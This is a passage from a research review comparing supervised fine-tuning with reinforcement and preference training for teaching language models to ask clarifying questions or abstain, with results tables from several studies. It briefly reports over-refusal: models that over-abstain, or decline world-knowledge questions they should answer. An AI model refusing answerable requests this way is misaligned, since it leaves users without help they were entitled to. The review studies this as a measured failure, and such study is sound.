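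With longer lists, the value of a question also depends on the questions that can follow it. If the reply can sort n items into m groups, it raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/n to m/n, which raises the expected reward by 2(m − 1)/n. A two-way split of eight items therefore adds 0.25, more than the 0.1 penalty for asking. With more than 20 items, a two-way split adds less than 0.1 if the assistant has to guess straight afterwards, but it may still be worthwhile because it makes the next question more useful. For the grey jacket, guessing at the start has an expected reward of −0.75, whereas asking all three questions and then answering earns 0.7.

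So in nearly every case, the best policy is to keep asking useful questions until one item is left. The game is a weak test of whether a model can weigh the penalty for asking a question, because with two items left, a question that tells them apart would be worth asking at any penalty below 1.

### Imitating an oracle

The SFT model learned from an oracle, a program given the correct item. At each step, the oracle asks about the property that best divides the remaining items, and it answers when only the correct item remains. Under this procedure, 1,701 of the 2,483 test dialogues need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two, and 48 either need three or more or can't be resolved.

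The oracle that produces these demonstrations needs to know the correct item and the exact set of remaining items at every step. Reinforcement learning needs only the outcome of each dialogue, although in this game the scripted user also has to know the correct item to reply.

Only about 9% of the roughly 11,000 real dialogues need two or more questions, so Khebour and Krishnaswamy created another 18,600 dialogues by changing the list and the correct item in real ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on both sets. The reinforcement learning methods started from the resulting model and used only the real dialogues.

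The last two columns of the table show how often a policy named the correct item after asking exactly as many questions as the oracle did. The results for GRPO, ArCHer and BACE are averages over five runs.

| Policy | Reward | Correct | Questions per dialogue | Two questions needed | Three questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 78.2% | 0.79 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Never ask | 0.584 | 79.2% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
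| Always ask once | 0.684 | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| SFT | 0.938 | 99.0% | 0.43 | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 0.39 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| SFT, then ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 0.40 | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| SFT, then BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 0.43 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The untrained model did worse than a policy of never asking, because it asked questions in 52% of the dialogues that needed none and in only 26% of those that needed at least one. But its prompt described it only as a shopping assistant, and didn't mention that it had to identify an item or that it could ask questions. Most of its "questions" were offers such as "Is there anything else you need help with?" A prompt that made it ask one question in every dialogue brought its reward to 0.684. This is a fairer baseline, but it is still far below SFT.

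SFT needed very little data to learn when to ask. After training on 150 real dialogues, the model had an F1 of 0.978 on the development set for asking when the request was ambiguous and not otherwise. However, this decision is easy because the list of items contains only one item when the request is clear, so the model only has to detect whether there are more.

Learning to choose good questions and stop at the right time took much more data. The model trained on 150 dialogues named the correct item in 35% of the development dialogues that needed at least two questions. Training on all the real dialogues raised this to 71%, and adding the synthetic ones raised it to about 87%.

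### Why GRPO struggled to credit questions

For each training dialogue, GRPO sampled four complete attempts and gave each attempt one score, the reward for the answer minus a penalty for the questions. All the tokens the model wrote in an attempt then received the same advantage.

Suppose an item takes two questions to identify. In two of four attempts, the model asks both and answers correctly, for a reward of 0.8 each time. In the third, it does the same but also repeats a question, and the reward is 0.7. In the fourth, it asks one useful question and then guesses wrongly, and the reward is −1.1. The advantages are about +0.62, +0.62, +0.49 and −1.73. Training therefore encourages the pointless repetition in the third attempt and discourages the useful question in the fourth.

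*TRACE* (2026) describes the same problem in search agents, where a shared score hides which step found the decisive evidence. *RTPO* (2026) points out that attempts at the same task soon reach different situations, so comparing their total scores doesn't show which action was better at a given turn.

GRPO's normalisation also exaggerates the advantage of lucky guesses. Suppose the model asks both questions in three attempts, earning 0.8 each time, and in the fourth asks one and guesses between the two remaining items. A correct guess earns 0.9 and gets an advantage of +1.73, while a wrong guess earns −1.1 and gets −1.73. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the advantages average to zero and these groups don't discourage guessing, even though guessing earns 0.9 less than asking on average.

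This may be partly why one of the five GRPO runs failed. After about 8,000 training dialogues, that run stopped asking second questions, and it finished with a reward of 0.881. The other four averaged about 0.937, almost the same as SFT. GRPO did worse on the development set, where its average reward was 0.828. The published mean and standard deviation imply that one run there never asked anything. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

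GRPO had little room to improve on SFT. A policy that identified every item with the oracle's number of questions would score about 0.957 on the test set, less than 0.02 above SFT. Because the SFT model was already so accurate, many groups probably had four equal rewards and so gave GRPO no learning signal. GRPO also made only 38 to 66 updates to the model over the whole training set. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how GRPO would do from a weaker starting point.

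### ArCHer

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) designed *ArCHer* to give credit to each message separately. It adds a critic, a second model trained on stored dialogues to predict how much reward will follow a given message. The language model then learns to write messages whose predicted reward is higher than the critic's baseline prediction for that point in the dialogue.

In the reference game, all five ArCHer runs finished below SFT. Their most common mistake was to give a final answer when they needed to ask one more question. In the grey jacket dialogue, ArCHer and GRPO both asked about the brand and the side of the scene, then chose the wrong one of the two remaining jackets. The SFT model asked a third question and chose the right jacket.

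Crediting each message separately evidently wasn't enough here, although the test may not show ArCHer at its best. The first 10 of its 28 training rounds updated only the critic, and its results were still improving when training ended. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also had to change how ArCHer chose questions, because the model often wrote an item's number instead of a property.

### BACE: training only the choice

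Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE (Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking), leaves the SFT model unchanged and trains a separate "chooser" to decide between asking and answering. Each turn has three steps:

1. A program removes the items that the shopper's replies have ruled out and adds the remaining ones to the prompt.
2. The frozen SFT model writes a possible question and a possible answer.
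3. The chooser predicts the reward of each, using the text along with facts such as the number of items left, and BACE sends the one with the higher prediction.

The chooser's training starts with 150 dialogues. At every step, the researchers copy the game and play it forward twice, once answering immediately and once asking first. This compares the two actions in the same situation, which GRPO's whole-dialogue scores don't do. The chooser then trains with reinforcement learning on the real dialogues, using the game's ordinary reward.

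The argument for separating the choice from the wording is that when one model does both with the same weights, correcting a bad decision to answer can also change how it writes questions. BACE keeps the model that writes the questions frozen, so training can't make them worse or better. In one dialogue with 39 possible items, BACE asked two questions that each only halved the list, then repeated the first one and guessed wrongly with ten items left. The chooser was right to keep asking, but the frozen model had offered it a useless question.

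BACE's reward is 0.940, only 0.002 higher than SFT's. Its clearest advantage is on the hardest dialogues, where it matched the oracle's number of questions and found the correct item in 27 of 48 cases, compared with 23 for SFT. On dialogues that need two questions, BACE did so in 157 of 184 cases and SFT in 158.

The comparison with GRPO and ArCHer is also uneven, because those methods had to infer which items the replies had ruled out, while a program gives BACE that information. With that information, the decision is easy. More than 99% of BACE's choices followed the rule "ask while more than one item is left", which a developer could write in a line of code. Khebour and Krishnaswamy don't report results for that rule on its own, or for GRPO with the list of remaining items in its prompt. Dong and colleagues use no training and instead calculate the value of each possible question while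 the model is running. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

BACE helped much more when the SFT model was weaker. An SFT model trained only on the real dialogues scored 0.908, and adding BACE raised this to 0.945, the best test result in the paper. So reinforcement learning can make up for a shortage of demonstrations that contain several questions, at least when it trains only the choice. BACE needed enough training to be reliable. When training stopped after 310 dialogues, four runs with the same random seed ended with development-set rewards between 0.712 and 0.932.

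Reinforcement learning may help more when good questions are harder to write. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) also separates the choice to ask or answer from the wording of the question, but it trains the choice with SFT and the wording with GRPO. The tasks are questions about photographs, such as whether a picture was taken in the first or second half of the year, which depends on where it was taken. On ClearVQA, a set of visual questions not used in training, GRPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's final answers from 16.5% to 34.5%. Replacing the model's ask-or-answer decisions with perfect ones added another 7 points. The SIMMC game, by contrast, needs only one simple question for each property, and SFT can teach those from fixed templates.

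### A perfect user and a ready-made list

All the SIMMC results come from one dataset and one base model. The scripted user always gives the correct value of the property asked about, whereas a real shopper may misremember a brand or give a vague reply. BACE would be especially vulnerable to such mistakes, because its program permanently removes every item that doesn't match a reply.

Deciding whether to ask would be much harder for a real assistant than it is in the game, because the assistant would also have to compile the list of items itself. If it left out the item the shopper meant, it might find only one match and answer without asking.

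Training with simulated users can still help real people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B to ask questions before writing a prompt for an image generator. The simulated users varied in how many questions they would answer. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely than the original model did, and it asked fewer questions. The study compared the trained model only with the original, so it doesn't show whether SFT would have worked as well.

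### Answering after the user replies

In the reference game, the final answer is easy once the questions have narrowed the list to one item. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, studied a harder case using PACIFIC, the financial questions on which Chen and colleagues tested ACT. In one example, a user asks for "net sales from cream and other" without giving the year. After learning the year, the model still has to find the right figure, and other questions also require a calculation.

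They trained two models with SFT and used GPT-4o to play the user and mark the answers. In this table, a final answer to an ambiguous question counts as correct only if the model asked for clarification first.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Correct, ambiguous questions | Correct, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 68.1% | 19.4% | 37.5% |
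| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 71.3% | 12.8% | 35.4% |

SFT taught both models to ask in about 70% of the ambiguous cases, and they still answered about 99% of the clear questions directly. But after asking, Llama gave a correct final answer only 28% of the time and Qwen only 18%. Su and Healey conclude that the main obstacle is answering correctly after clarification.

That conclusion is partly right, but two other problems also lower the scores. The models were wrong on more than 60% of the clear questions, so they had trouble with the tables and calculations even when nothing was missing. The simulated user also replied "irrelevant" whenever the model's question didn't match the reference question, so some wrong answers came from asking for the wrong detail, or from asking a sensible question that the dataset didn't include.

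More imitation data improved accuracy slightly. When Su and Healey added exchanges written by GPT-4o to each training dialogue, Llama's accuracy over all questions rose from 34% to 38% with one extra exchange, and to at most 41% with more.

Li and colleagues' GRPO method instead rewards each question for its effect on the answer, and they also tested it on PACIFIC. Their 7-billion-parameter model's answers after clarification had an F1 of 0.768, compared with 0.700 without the reward for individual questions. Their SFT model never asked a question, so it has no answers after clarification to compare. Su and Healey's results show that SFT can teach a model to ask on the same dataset, so this failure probably comes more from Li and colleagues' training data or setup than from a limit of imitation.

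## Which gains survive stronger baselines, new domains and further training

In the experiments so far, preference or reward training has scored between slightly below SFT and 34 points above it. The table lists the main comparisons. Each gain is measured on that study's own main score, so the sizes are not comparable between rows. A dash means no figure is known.

| Study and model | What SFT imitated | Gain over SFT | Cost | Outside the training domain | Runs |
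|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (DPO), Llama 2 7B | Own answers and "I don't know" | +3 points | 8 points fewer correct abstentions | −3 points on Natural Questions | – |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Best of three imitation baselines | +34 and +12 points | On Qwen, 3.5 points fewer correct answers | +5 points on school mathematics | – |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues (binary reward), Qwen3 8B | Best of eight whole replies | 23 points less fabrication | Half as many claims per biography | Almost no gain in a rerun with other training prompts | – |
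| AWA-RL, Qwen2.5 7B | A larger model's searches and refusals | +0.03 RA-F1 | None in correct answers | +0.01 on HotpotQA | – |
| EchoSpec, Qwen2.5 7B | Long searches, some abstentions | −1.4 points | – | 18 points fewer switches to planted false claims | – |
| Abstain-R1, Qwen2.5 3B | A larger model's replies, extra data | +1 point | Names 8.5 points fewer gaps | Less accurate than the untrained model on retrieved documents | – |
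| ACT, Zephyr 7B | The same 50 to 250 conversations | +0.6 to +21.7 points | – | – | – |
| TO-GATE, Mistral 7B | Own best conversations | +9 points | – | – | – |
| BALAR (DPO), Llama 3.1 8B | A larger model's chosen questions | +1.9 or −0.6 points | – | – | 18 |
| AskBench, Qwen2.5 7B | Dialogues from the same pipeline | +19 points | Answers fewer clear requests directly | +0.36 on HealthBench, with the training judge | – |
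| SpeakRL, Qwen2.5 7B | Successful dialogues only | +17 points (GRPO or DPO) | – | – | 5 tests |
| Reference game, Qwen2.5 7B | An oracle's questions | −0.012 (GRPO), +0.002 (BACE) | – | – | 5 |

The table leaves out IntentRL because its SFT scores appear only in a chart. No model in the table has more than 8 billion parameters, and TruthRL's gains were smaller on larger models. The lack of repeated runs is also a worry, because a single run can be misleading. In one of the five GRPO runs in the reference game, the model stopped asking second questions.

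### Stronger baselines

Preference and reward optimisation gain the least over SFT where SFT had the best targets. In the reference game, reinforcement learning added almost nothing to a model trained to imitate an oracle, and DPO added little after SFT on BALAR's carefully chosen questions. More SFT data also reduced ACT's lead on database requests and Abstain-R1's overall lead. Including answerable examples in the training data helps SFT too, as in Jain and colleagues' refusal experiments.

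The gains from DPO after SFT in TO-GATE and from TruthRL on Qwen hold up better, since both methods clearly beat supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered output. But TruthRL's fine-tuning baseline, RFT, kept only one reply per question, whereas GRPO learns from a whole group of replies.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of mismatch in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using mathematics problems rather than abstention. Their GRPO run sampled eight replies per problem. SFT on one correct reply per problem roughly matched GRPO on mathematics but did worse on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. Giving SFT as many correct replies as GRPO had produced, about 39,000, closed most of that gap. Adding about 98,000 replies with wrong final answers, to match GRPO's total, closed the rest.

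I don't expect the benefit of that last step to carry over to abstention. Hou and colleagues explain the benefit by noting that a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can still contain correct steps. But a reply that confidently gives the wrong birthday has nothing worth imitating, and SFT on such replies would teach the model to fabricate. A fair test for abstention would therefore match only the number of good replies.

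Replies from the GRPO-trained model were also better SFT targets than replies from the larger Qwen3-14B. The best full-sized mixture, with 90% of replies from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, beat GRPO on the other reasoning tests. SFT's best result therefore depended on a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that a developer could skip that stage. Part of the original gap also seems to come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B reply per problem scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would give.

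### New domains

Hou and colleagues dispute a slogan from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Chu and colleagues used two tasks whose rules they could change between training and testing. In a card game, the model combines the values of four cards in a calculation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learns to give directions such as "north" and must then use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task has a text version and a version with images.

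Llama-3.2-Vision-11B first received a round of SFT, then either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with equal computation for both options. The table shows success under the changed rules. For navigation, this is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
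| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The drop to 1.3% is what one would expect from a model that keeps saying "north" when the prompt asks for "left". The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller, at least in the card game, and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. The score under the new rule rose by 0.5 points with one round of checking and by 6 points with ten.

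Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable starting point. Without the first round of SFT, every run on the text card game failed because the checker couldn't score the base model's rambling replies. Runs that started from a model with too much SFT also failed, and the model kept applying the training rule. The cold starts described earlier could likewise instil a behaviour that later rewards can't undo.

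*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) argues that SFT's failure to generalise comes from its data. When the prompts varied during training, SFT models coped with new instructions. Adding written-out reasoning to the targets helped the models solve harder problems, such as those with five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines on the paper's benchmarks.

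The abstention results only partly support the claim that preference and reward optimisation generalise better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). TruthRL preserved performance on school mathematics while SFT and R-Tuning severely damaged it, but RFT, which is also imitation, did little damage. Other results contradict the claim. Cheng and colleagues' preference methods fell below SFT on Natural Questions, and Abstain-R1, whose reinforcement learning stage used only mathematics, became more likely to decline world-knowledge questions it should have answered.

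*DeclineCraft*, the outside test of Abstain-R1, also tested Trust-Align 3B, another model fine-tuned to abstain, on questions about the game Minecraft. The unanswerable questions concern items added to the game after the document collection ends, such as copper horse armour. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of these, compared with 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Some models without this fine-tuning had a similar balance between the two rates.

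#### Dialogue games

The nearest general evidence on clarifying questions comes from dialogue games, where a model has to gather or convey information over several turns. *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven games, including Taboo, where one player describes a word without using certain other words. It then tested the model on new rounds of those games, eight unfamiliar games and ordinary benchmarks. SFT trained the model to imitate successful games played by many different models, while GRPO trained it on its own play. Game scores combine how often the model completes a game within the rules and how well it plays.

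| Training | Familiar games | New games | Knowledge and reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
| SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| SFT, then DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |

SFT improved play on familiar games far more than GRPO did, but only GRPO improved play on new ones, and it did so without harming other skills. DPO didn't have this advantage. Like SFT, it learned from fixed data, because its preference pairs came from recorded games.

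The results change with model size. On Llama 3.1 70B, SFT raised the score on new games from 47.4 to 54.4, but the knowledge and reasoning score still fell from 60.6 to 44.9. Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to run GRPO on that model, so it's unclear whether GRPO would have kept its advantage on new games at that size.

#### Factuality and "proactivity"

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the EACL conference, compared SFT with several preference methods on LLaMA-7B, including PPO, DPO and KTO. KTO is a relative of DPO that needs only a good-or-bad label for each reply. The paper concludes that models trained with DPO and KTO keep their factual accuracy best on unfamiliar prompts.

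The lead over SFT is small and inconsistent. On one unfamiliar dataset, with little sampling randomness, the factuality score fell by 14.1 points for SFT, 14.6 for DPO, 12.5 for KTO and 17.3 for PPO. With more randomness, it fell by 10.3 points for DPO and 13.5 for SFT.

The difference is much larger on safety. On one unfamiliar set of harmful requests, the SFT model complied with 91%, DPO with 3% and PPO with under 1%. But only the DPO and PPO models had seen safety data, so the data changed along with the objective, as with the Tülu checkpoints. "Proactivity" here means suggesting a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request, so the study has no bearing on clarifying questions.

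Whether SFT or preference optimisation works better can depend on the task. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on matched data containing misleading patterns, such as correct answers that always include a date. On wider tests, SFT was usually better at questions about documents, scoring about 40 to 48% against 30 to 34% for the other two on some of them. The preference methods were better at mathematics. One pattern made "no answer" the preferred reply to questions about documents. When the share of such examples rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy dropped sharply because the data mix led the models to over-abstain.

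### Further training

A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own facts may stop the assistant from saying "I don't know". *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which both already abstained well. Each model was fine-tuned on one of three sets of new facts, two invented and one drawn from recent news. It was then asked questions it had no way of answering, and people judged whether it admitted this. The ranges below cover the three sets.

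| Further training | Abstention, Llama 3 8B | Abstention, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, all parameters | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Experience replay, which mixes in other data | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

When asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's), the original Llama model answered that it had no information. After ordinary SFT on unrelated facts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

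SEAT, the researchers' own method, freezes a randomly chosen 80% of the parameters. It also swaps the subject of each training question for an invented one and penalises the model for responding differently from the original model. This discourages the model from inventing a birthplace for a stranger when it learns where one person was born. On Llama with one of the sets, the penalty alone kept abstention at 63%, freezing alone at 81%, and both together at 95%. The models still recalled known facts about 99% of the time, so they weren't declining everything.

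This is a harsh test, because the models were trained until they could recite the new facts almost perfectly and, under ordinary SFT, every target was an answer. SFT does not inherently cause the loss. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Between an early stopping point and the end of training, the share of test questions the model answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%, and its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8%. With the original answers as targets, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

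Reinforcement learning can also reduce abstention, as it did in Shi and colleagues' runs on solvable mathematics and, slightly, in the RLVR stage that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. In all of these cases, the later training rewarded or demonstrated only answering.

None of these studies compares a model taught to abstain by SFT with one taught by reward after both receive the same further training. Nor does any test whether a model that has learned to ask clarifying questions still does so after further training. They provide only general evidence on whether the teaching method affects how long the behaviour lasts.

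#### Why on-policy training may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because it is on-policy, meaning it trains on replies sampled from the current model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. They tried dozens of settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six benchmarks of older skills. Training with GRPO taught the model the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached similar scores only at the expense of older skills, most of all in mathematics.

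The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's replies had moved on the new task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right],$$

where τ is the new task, π₀ the original model and π the trained one. In a small image-classification experiment, this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had done the training. In the language models it accounted for 71%.

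The earlier Lion Air question shows why reinforcement learning and SFT can move a model by different amounts. The model replies "Jakarta" 30% of the time, "I don't know" 50%, and with a correct full sentence 20%. Suppose training rewards both correct replies equally. The closest model that is always right keeps those two replies in their original ratio, 60% to 40%. Its KL divergence from the original, with the new model placed first in the formula, is ln 2, about 0.69. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient reinforcement learning ends at the closest model that is always right. A model that has learned by SFT to say only "Jakarta" is also always right, but its divergence is ln(1/0.3), about 1.20.

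Two further experiments separate the effect of the replies' source from that of the objective. On the science task, training on the model's own newly generated correct replies caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, an offline preference method that also learns from wrong replies, behaved like SFT. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which labels required the least change to the model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model protected the old skills, and SFT can also do this with the right targets.

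A later paper, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), also finds that models forget less after reinforcement learning than after SFT, and that SFT on replies produced by reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. But its results weaken the rule that a larger divergence means more forgetting, because the correlation between the two is only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on five tasks in a row. With SFT, average accuracy fell from 62.8% straight after each task to 40.3% at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%, a loss about half as large as SFT's but still substantial. Another reinforcement learning method, GSPO, learned more and then lost 14 points.

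Luo and colleagues object that the usual KL penalty measures change on the current task's prompts, while forgetting depends on change on the old tasks' prompts. That objection seems especially strong for abstention, because later training data may contain no prompts where the model should decline. A model could change little on solvable problems and still start inventing missing information. SEAT applies its penalty to altered questions about unknown subjects, which may be why it preserved abstention so well.

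*RL's Razor* doesn't show whether reinforcement learning preserves abstention, because none of its older benchmarks measures it. In the dialogue games, GRPO after SFT restored the model's general skills, but the model's score on the familiar games fell from 40.1 to 24.3, even though GRPO was training on those games. A model that learns to ask clarifying questions in a cold start could lose some of that skill in a similar way.

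### Human users

The comparisons in the table all use fixed test questions or simulated users. M R and colleagues tested a reward-trained model with people but did not compare it with an SFT model. Ask2Decide also included some sessions with human operators, but the models in those sessions had not been specifically trained to ask questions.

A direct test would have the same people use an SFT model and a reward-trained one, without telling them which was which, and count the tasks completed and the questions that wasted their time. This would be most informative for AskBench and SpeakRL, where the same model scored the questions during training and simulated the user in the test.
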